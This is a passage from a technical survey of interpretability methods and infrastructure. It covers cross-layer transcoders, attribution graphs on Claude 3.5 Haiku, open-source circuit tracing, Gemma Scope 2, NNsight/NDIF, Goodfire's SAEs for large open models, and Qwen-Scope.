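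Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on the smaller Pythia model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A model often strengthens the same feature over many layers, and transcoders trained separately for each layer turn this into a long chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents. Their paper, the first of Anthropic's two, avoids such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one latent can write to many layers. The latents at layer ℓ read the residual stream there:

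a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each latent has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for its own layer and each later layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

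On one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they can hide how the model works. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model itself does this, the CLT's version is wrong, because it puts all the Copenhagen latents at the first layer.

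Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. Haiku's largest CLT had 30 million latents across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. The small model's largest CLT had 10 million latents. When this CLT replaced all the small model's MLPs at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half the test prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the researchers chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, but a CLT alone is still a poor substitute for the model.

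### Why frozen attention makes the links linear

The researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the CLT's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back so that all activations match the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the denominators used to normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run.

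An attention head multiplies the vector at each token it attends to by a fixed matrix and outputs a weighted sum of the results. Suppose a head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.8. If a latent's contribution to the vector at "Dallas" doubles, its contribution through the head also doubles, as long as the weight stays at 0.8. In the real model, the change might also raise the weight to 0.9, and the effect would no longer be proportional. Freezing the weights keeps the effect proportional, and freezing the denominators turns normalisation into division by a constant. With the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinearity left is the latents' activation function, so the value of each latent before that function is an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors.

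### Building, pruning and testing a graph

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

E(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the value of s. The factor w(s→t) adds up every route from the decoder directions of s to the encoder direction of t, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads. One backward pass from t, with gradients blocked at the frozen parts and the MLP outputs, gives all the edges into t.

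Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In an invented example, "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output "Austin". "Texas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly, so its total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They then group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

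A graph describes the corrected substitute, which may reach the same output as the model by a different mechanism. The researchers therefore test their conclusions on the original model. They suppress a supernode, often by reversing the sign of its latents' values, and measure the effects on other latents and on the output. For pairs of latents, the influence predicted by the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse over many layers.

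### Two-step recall and rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed two routes to this answer. In one, Haiku first identified the state. "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with "say a capital" latents to promote "Austin". The other route was a memorised link, which appeared in the graph as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

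Suppressing the "Dallas" latents in Haiku weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and Haiku produced other state capitals. The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find latents for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, Haiku's output was "Sacramento". This result is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer.

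In the other case, which concerns poetry, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. To find where the plan mattered, they suppressed both words and added a latent for "green" at one token at a time, which had an effect only at the line break.

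The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" latents in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the CLT lacks latents for some of the words.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are among the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

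One of the main problems is that the method freezes attention, so its graphs don't show why the model attended to a particular word. Given a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph only traces this to the earlier "Sally". Olsson and colleagues had already explained this kind of attention with induction heads in 2022, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards here. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that Haiku copied the letter B but not how it recognised B as the right answer.

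Errors sometimes dominate the graphs. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents, but a model's behavior may depend on a latent being suppressed. And latents are often too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them.

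These gaps limit the method's usefulness for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find dangerous reasoning would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed it.

Anthropic published interactive graphs, the code for viewing them, pseudocode for pruning and advice on training CLTs. It did not release the weights of Haiku, the 18-layer model or any of the CLTs. As with the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders can explore only the examples Anthropic chose, so they can't check the estimate of one in four. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT on an open-weight model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million on Gemma 2 9B.

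### The open-source circuit tracer

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Hanna had previously led the study of how GPT-2 compares years. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built a web version that needs no programming.

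The first release of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with per-layer transcoders. The Gemma transcoders came from the 2024 Gemma Scope suite, so the library's developers didn't have to train any for that model. Support for Qwen3 4B and for cross-layer transcoders came later. A model's transcoders often take up much more memory than the model, so the library leaves their decoders on disk and loads them when needed. This made it possible to trace models with up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU, while the largest model in earlier open-source work had 2 billion.

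Other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI released the Attribute library, and the interpretability company Goodfire used CLTs to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. Researchers from both groups and from Anthropic, Decode and Google DeepMind compared results in a joint review led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

#### What the open models reproduced

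According to the joint review, the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs usually made sense, though parts were missing or impossible to interpret. Anthropic's announcement mentions multi-step reasoning and multilingual behaviour in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The reviewers found the mechanisms in these small models less exciting than those in Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders also kept their advantage over per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, capturing more of the computation even with the same number of parameters. But the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse, and they are much easier to train. For Llama 3.2 1B, storing every layer's activations for a billion tokens would take over 130 TB, so most groups have to generate them during training.

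The replications also raised a doubt about Anthropic's account of arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that used "lookup table" latents to find its last digit. But other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. The review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such structures into separate latents for different combinations of inputs. The lookup table may therefore partly reflect the transcoder's design rather than the model's method.

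#### The missing rhyme plan

Haiku's rhyme planning has been harder to reproduce. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a latent as evidence of planning if its decoder direction promoted a later word, and if subtracting that direction early removed the later word and also changed the next token and at least one word in between. Using Gemma Scope SAEs, they found no such latents for "habit". Latents that promoted the word affected the output only at the last step.

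This result comes from one poem, and Lindsey and colleagues had found planned words in only about half of Haiku's poems. Gemma did sometimes meet the same conditions for planning on programming tasks. In one case, it was about to write a comma inside a sorting command, and an early latent already promoted the "1" that would later select the column to sort by. Suppressing that latent made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

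Later work suggests that model size matters, but the results differ between model families and methods:

- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models plan better on other tasks but use little planning in couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time.
- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from earlier activations. In Gemma 3, the signal at the line break rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Probes show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.
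- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that an earlier study had steered rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but at a different position from the line break that mattered in Haiku. The open CLTs it used were 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's.

An outside researcher who finds no plan in a small model therefore can't tell whether the model doesn't plan or the dictionary lacks a latent for the planned word. Testing Haiku with a narrow CLT would help separate these explanations, but only Anthropic can run that test.

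Outsiders have made more progress on attention. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, that includes attention in the graphs.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of basic SAE research in March 2025, but in December it released its largest suite yet. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The original suite covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model and had no transcoders for models above 2 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement said the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

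| Type | Layers | Widths | Target active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, at three sites | All | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| SAE, at three sites | Four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K; 1M for the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoder | All | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoder | Four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoder | Four per model, together | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
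| CLT, for the 270M and 1B models only | All, together | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

Every dictionary in the table also has a version for the instruct model. McDougall and colleagues made these by further training the base model's dictionaries on conversations made up of real users' prompts and Gemma's answers. Researchers can therefore compare a base latent with its fine-tuned counterpart, which was possible with the first suite at only three layers of one model.

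The SAEs use the Matryoshka design that did well in SAEBench, and an added penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

Crosscoders are a compromise between SAEs and CLTs. Each crosscoder covers four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Each latent reads from one of these layers and helps reconstruct the activations at that layer and any later ones in the set. It can therefore represent a feature that persists or develops across layers, but a crosscoder doesn't reproduce what the MLPs compute.

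#### Why the CLTs stop at 1 billion parameters

In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer's latents need a decoder for every layer, the second layer's latents need one for every layer but the first, and so on. A model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 blocks of decoder weights, compared with L for separate transcoders.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Decoder blocks in a CLT | CLT released |
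|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 171 | Yes |
| 1B | 26 | 351 | Yes |
| 4B | 34 | 595 | No |
| 12B | 48 | 1,176 | No |
| 27B | 62 | 1,953 | No |

The decoder blocks are also bigger in larger models because the residual stream is wider, with 1,152 dimensions in the 1B model and 5,376 in the 27B. With 16,384 latents per layer, the CLT decoders would have 6.6 billion weights for the 1B model and 172 billion for the 27B. Separate transcoders for each layer of the 27B would have only 5.5 billion decoder weights. Training usually stores four numbers for every weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages). At 32 bits per number, the CLT for the 27B would therefore need about 2.75 TB of memory, which would take at least 35 GPUs with 80 GB each. A crosscoder on four layers has only ten decoder blocks regardless of model size, which helps explain why DeepMind could provide crosscoders for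 all five models.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the computing demands of the multi-layer dictionaries in several ways. Their software skips inactive latents, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also split the decoder weights across many processors, though this doesn't reduce the total number of weights. Finally, they started training from the finished single-layer dictionaries. Matryoshka training puts the most important latents first, so they took the first latents from each layer, leaving out any that closely matched one already chosen.

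#### How the CLTs compare with transcoders

DeepMind compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders by making attribution graphs for the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B. The CLT needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output, as Anthropic had found. The published comparison uses a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", so it only weakly supports the general claim.

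DeepMind also tested skip connections, which add a linear term W_skip x to a transcoder's output so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation. Skip connections improved reconstruction and, on the same prompt, concentrated more of the influence in fewer latents. The joint review had found that they reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally made the graphs capture less of the computation. DeepMind released transcoders and CLTs with and without skip connections, so others can test which result holds more widely.

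Outside researchers can now make CLT graphs on Gemma 3 1B, but that model showed the weakest sign of rhyme planning in the probe tests. On Gemma 3 27B, which showed the strongest sign, they have to use per-layer transcoders and follow longer chains. Many may prefer to stay with smaller models anyway. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) tested whether GPT-5 mini could label the latents in graphs made with Gemma 2 2B and the transcoders from 2024.

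## Reaching open models of 70 billion parameters and more

Nearly all the outside research described so far used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, even after developers had released the weights of much larger ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this gap in 2024. They took the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 that experimented on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although much stronger open-weight models were available.

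In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight release had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model researchers studied. By 2024, it had 10.3 times as many.

These figures are only a rough guide. All the papers come from one survey's reference list, so they reflect what its writers chose to cite. Some models, mostly older ones similar to BERT, had no published MMLU score, so the researchers gave them the score of the model closest in size. Recording only the largest model in each paper also makes the field look more up to date than it was. The count doesn't show why people chose small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering and hardware barriers, but someone who picked Pythia for its checkpoints might have chosen it even with unlimited hardware.

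The count ends in 2024, and repeating it with the same threshold would now reveal little about model size, since even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores above 40%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about their mechanisms may widen as models grow, but this warning doesn't update the count. None of the eight studies of released dictionaries compared earlier, from 2024 to 2026, used a model larger than 9 billion parameters. They are not a representative sample, but they suggest that researchers have moved to more capable models that are not much larger.

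Results from small models may not apply to large ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks which other models are likely to contain a circuit found in GPT-2, and what would justify that conclusion. It mentions a hypothesis that larger models trained on more data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If their mechanisms also become more similar, a finding about one large model would be better evidence about other large models than a finding about GPT-2 is.

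### NNsight and NDIF

A researcher who wants to experiment on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B normally has to run it across many GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separated the experiment from running the model. Their Python library, NNsight, records the steps of the experiment. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service supported by the US National Science Foundation, then carries them out on a copy of the model already in memory.

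NNsight records an experiment as an intervention graph, a set of operations with links that show which values each one needs. One example copies an activation from one prompt to another in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The user starts a tracing block with two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. NNsight needs only the model's configuration at this point, which gives the size of every activation. It doesn't need the weights.
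2. The user writes ordinary PyTorch code that copies the output of layer 5 from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre". NNsight doesn't run the code yet. It adds each operation to the graph, with one link that reads from the model's computation and another that writes back to it.
3. The user marks the values to keep, such as the final scores for the next token. NNsight will delete any other value from memory once no remaining operation needs it.
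4. When the block ends, NNsight runs the graph on the user's own machine or sends it to NDIF as a text file. The user chooses between them with a single setting.
5. The model runs, and whenever it reaches a layer that the graph refers to, the graph's operations run before the model continues. The prediction for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an edit at layer 5 can't depend on what the same run later produces at layer 20. A researcher who needs that value can run the model twice in one session and use the first run's result in the second.

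NDIF splits a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B across GPUs and sends the whole graph to each part. If an operation needs an activation spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles the activation, applies the operation and splits the result again. The researcher can therefore write the experiment as if the model were on one machine.

Many people can share one loaded copy because each graph is attached only during its own run and can't alter the stored weights. In the version Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, graphs ran one at a time, and simultaneous runs were planned. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, lets researchers run any code on a model, so each needs a separate copy.

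The researchers timed activation patching on the indirect-object task with OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters. On a local machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF had loaded the models in advance and added only a roughly constant communication delay. NDIF was faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The researchers also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send activations to the user's computer for editing and then back. None of these tests measured how long users wait for the 405-billion-parameter model when many request it at once.

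NDIF offers only the open models its operators have loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models without revealing the weights.

The service is best suited to experiments that return a few numbers, whereas training an SAE takes billions of activations. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose residual stream has 16,384 dimensions, the activations of one layer for a billion tokens take up about 33 TB at 16 bits per number. Sending them to the researcher over the 60 MB/s connection used in the Petals comparison would take more than six days. It makes more sense to collect the activations and train the SAE where the model runs, as the interpretability company Goodfire did.

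### Goodfire's dictionaries for larger models

Goodfire has trained SAEs for three open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | SAEs | What Goodfire made available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | One, at layer 50 | Hosted access from 2024, withdrawn by February 2026; download from January 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two, trained on different text | Both SAEs, one training dataset, databases of example passages |
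| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One, at a single layer | No download announced; a demonstration at an event space |

#### Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire trained its sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama 3.3 70B on real conversations between people and chatbots. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, an average of 121 of its latents are active per token, compared with 91 for a similar SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes groups of latents for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming, physics and the sounds and letters of words.

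In one demonstration, Goodfire raised a latent for talking like a pirate and asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy. Claude scored the answers for coherence and pirate style. A few pirate expressions appeared at a steering strength of 0.4, and the whole style changed at about 0.5. At 0.6 most facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.0 many were wrong, and some quantities were given in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude, which hadn't been asked to check the facts, still gave a high score. Steering benchmarks that rely on a language model's ratings can likewise miss damage that the rating criteria don't cover.

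Goodfire also found that narrow, sparse SAEs in the middle of the model worked better for steering, while classification would likely benefit from wider SAEs in early or late layers. A single SAE at one layer is therefore a compromise between the two uses.

#### DeepSeek R1

R1, released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for R1, one trained on a range of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Goodfire called them the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. Some latents represented behaviors typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking after a mistake.

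Steering R1 failed at the first token of its reasoning and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. As evidence, Goodfire points to tokens with unusually strong activations near the end of the opening. In other models, such tokens normally occur at the start of the response.

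Goodfire also found that as it increased the strength of some latents, R1 first changed its behaviour as intended, then returned to normal, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. One of these latents made R1 answer quickly, and another made it replace multiplication with division in a simple problem. Goodfire hypothesises that the model detects its own confusion and corrects course, as it learned to do in training. If so, steering would be a less reliable way to suppress, say, dishonest answers in reasoning models. But Goodfire gives only a handful of examples and says it has not systematically studied how often R1 reverts or why.

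#### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, in November 2025. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire explains how it collected the model's activations for 3 billion tokens overnight. This would have taken nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, so Goodfire modified SGLang, open-source software for running large models at high speed.

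SGLang is fast partly because it packs pieces of unrelated documents into the same batch, cuts long documents into chunks and spreads the model over eight GPUs. All of this makes it harder to save an activation together with a record of the token it came from. Goodfire's version works as follows:

1. It feeds the model finished texts, so the model can process many tokens at once. Generating new text one token at a time would be much slower.
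2. It reads the residual stream just after a layer's MLP output has been added. By then the eight GPUs have merged their partial results, so there is no need to assemble the activation from pieces.
3. It copies the activation to spare memory on the same GPU, and the model carries on. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
4. Another process sorts the mixed batches back into documents, labels each activation with its document and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

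One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so ten machines needed about six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken almost a week. The activations from just one layer took up 33 TB.

Goodfire trained an SAE on activations from K2 Thinking and used its latents to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. The post describing this work gives much more detail about the engineering than about the SAE, and outside researchers can't test the latents without a copy of the SAE. They can download K2 Thinking and the standard version of SGLang, but they would have to rebuild the rest.

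### Hosted access and downloads

Goodfire's hosted service was the easiest way to use its SAE for people without the two 80 GB GPUs that Llama 3.3 70B requires. They could search for latents and steer the model from an ordinary computer. By February 2026, a little over a year after launching them, Goodfire had withdrawn both the demonstration and the API. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments on the service, but those who downloaded the SAE in 2025 can still run it with the same Llama weights.

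A host also decides what users can see. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from its SAE for the 70B model and 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Some were dead, and most of the others concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, so the filtered SAEs lack the latents that are important for studying how a model represents violence. Safety researchers could ask for the unfiltered versions by email.

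NDIF carries some of the same risk, since it depends on grants and on its operators' choice of models. But its server code and NNsight are public, so if the service closed, researchers with enough hardware could run their existing code themselves.

### How far open weights trail closed models

Studying the largest open-weight models is more useful if they resemble the closed models that most people worry about. Several groups have estimated how many months open models are behind closed ones.

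Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a gap in score about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), who report the newer estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap is probably larger.

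Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It estimated that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this calculation is simplified and such trends often change.

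Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The company promised to release the weights on 27 July. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects judged that K3 had cut the lag from six to nine months to three to five. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary score on Epoch's index exactly matched the trend for Chinese models.

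*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares individual releases. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on a common index and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
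| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By this measure the lag has no clear trend, since it was almost as short for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as for K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The lag also grows between releases. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely by task. In Mozilla's comparison, K3 was ahead of every closed model at building websites but clearly behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at professional office work. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found a smaller gap on narrow cybersecurity tasks than on other tasks. An outside researcher could therefore study how a model writes web pages using weights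 close to the best available, but would have to use a model further behind the best closed ones to study how it uses very long documents.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its network for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the other parts. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, K3's successor with the same number of parameters, lists the model's weights as 8-bit.

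| Precision | Weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | Machines with eight 141 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 2 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 3 |
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 5, with almost no room for anything else |

These are minimums for loading the model. Gradients and the cache for a million-token text need more memory. At 8 bits, K3 takes more than three times as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, and few academic groups can run even the Llama model.

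For most outside researchers, the gap is therefore much wider than four months. In September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the index that Mozilla used. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind.

### Who releases the strongest weights

In 2023 and 2024, outside researchers relied heavily on Meta's Llama models, but Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through an API, according to Epoch's data. Alibaba released the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, but two months later it offered the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only through an API, and it did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026. These decisions don't affect the weights already released, but researchers who have spent years on Llama can't examine how Meta's newest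 model differs from it.

Other Chinese companies have taken the lead. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the best open-weight model in September 2026, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot AI overtook Xiaomi in November by releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode. American companies still publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google DeepMind released the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. But in Raschka's comparison, Ergo was about three months behind the Chinese leader.

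Chinese companies also supply most of the open models in heavy use. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. It also reports that Washington debated a ban that summer but decided against it. Any future US restriction on Chinese models could keep some university laboratories from studying K3, while more American open models would give them an alternative.

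The strongest models also come with little information about their training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers can look for a circuit in K3, but unlike with Pythia or OLMo, they can't find out which training text produced it.

### Weights without dictionaries

A group that can run K3 can record activations, train probes, patch activations between prompts and steer with the difference between two average activations, all without a dictionary such as an SAE. In AxBench, simple methods did better than SAEs at detecting and producing concepts researchers could name in advance. A dictionary is more useful when researchers don't know what to look for or want to trace a computation from latent to latent.

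Few public dictionaries exist for models of this size. Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and R1, but researchers can't use them to make the attribution graphs described earlier, which need a transcoder for every layer. Extending the Kimi K2 Thinking collection to one site in each of the model's 61 layers would take about 2 petabytes of storage. Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, so a large company could store 2 petabytes, but hardly any university could. Qwen-Scope added SAEs for Qwen models in 2026.

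A dictionary is also of limited use to people who can't run the model. Goodfire therefore published databases of the passages that most strongly activate each R1 latent, which anyone can read on a laptop. Those readers are in much the same position as readers of Anthropic's online viewers for Claude, except that someone with enough GPUs can test R1's latents on new text and publish the results for others to check.

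New releases can also make an SAE out of date. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro's weights about 100 days after the date it had promised for K3's weights. A group that spent those months training an SAE for K3 would have to test whether it still worked on K3.1 Pro, since SAEs don't always transfer even between the base and chat versions of one model.

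## Qwen-Scope and tools that need no dictionary, 2026

In 2026, researchers had more released dictionaries to choose from than ever, but also more reasons to try working without one. In spring, Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven of its models. In May, Anthropic published a method that translates activations into English. In autumn, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that people can interpret a model's own neurons after all.

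### Alibaba's dictionaries for Qwen

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Layers | Width | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B base | 28 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3 8B base | 36 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B base | 24 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B base | 32 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
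| Qwen3.5 27B instruct | 64 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B base | 48 | 32K or 128K | 50 for the narrow SAEs, 100 for the wide ones |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B base | 40 | 32K or 128K | 50 for the narrow SAEs, 100 for the wide ones |

Each model has two groups of SAEs, each with one SAE per layer. The seven models have 272 layers in total, so the 14 groups contain 544 SAEs. The 30B and 35B models are mixtures of experts that use about 3 billion parameters for each token. The largest dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has 27 billion, the same as the largest model in Gemma Scope 2.

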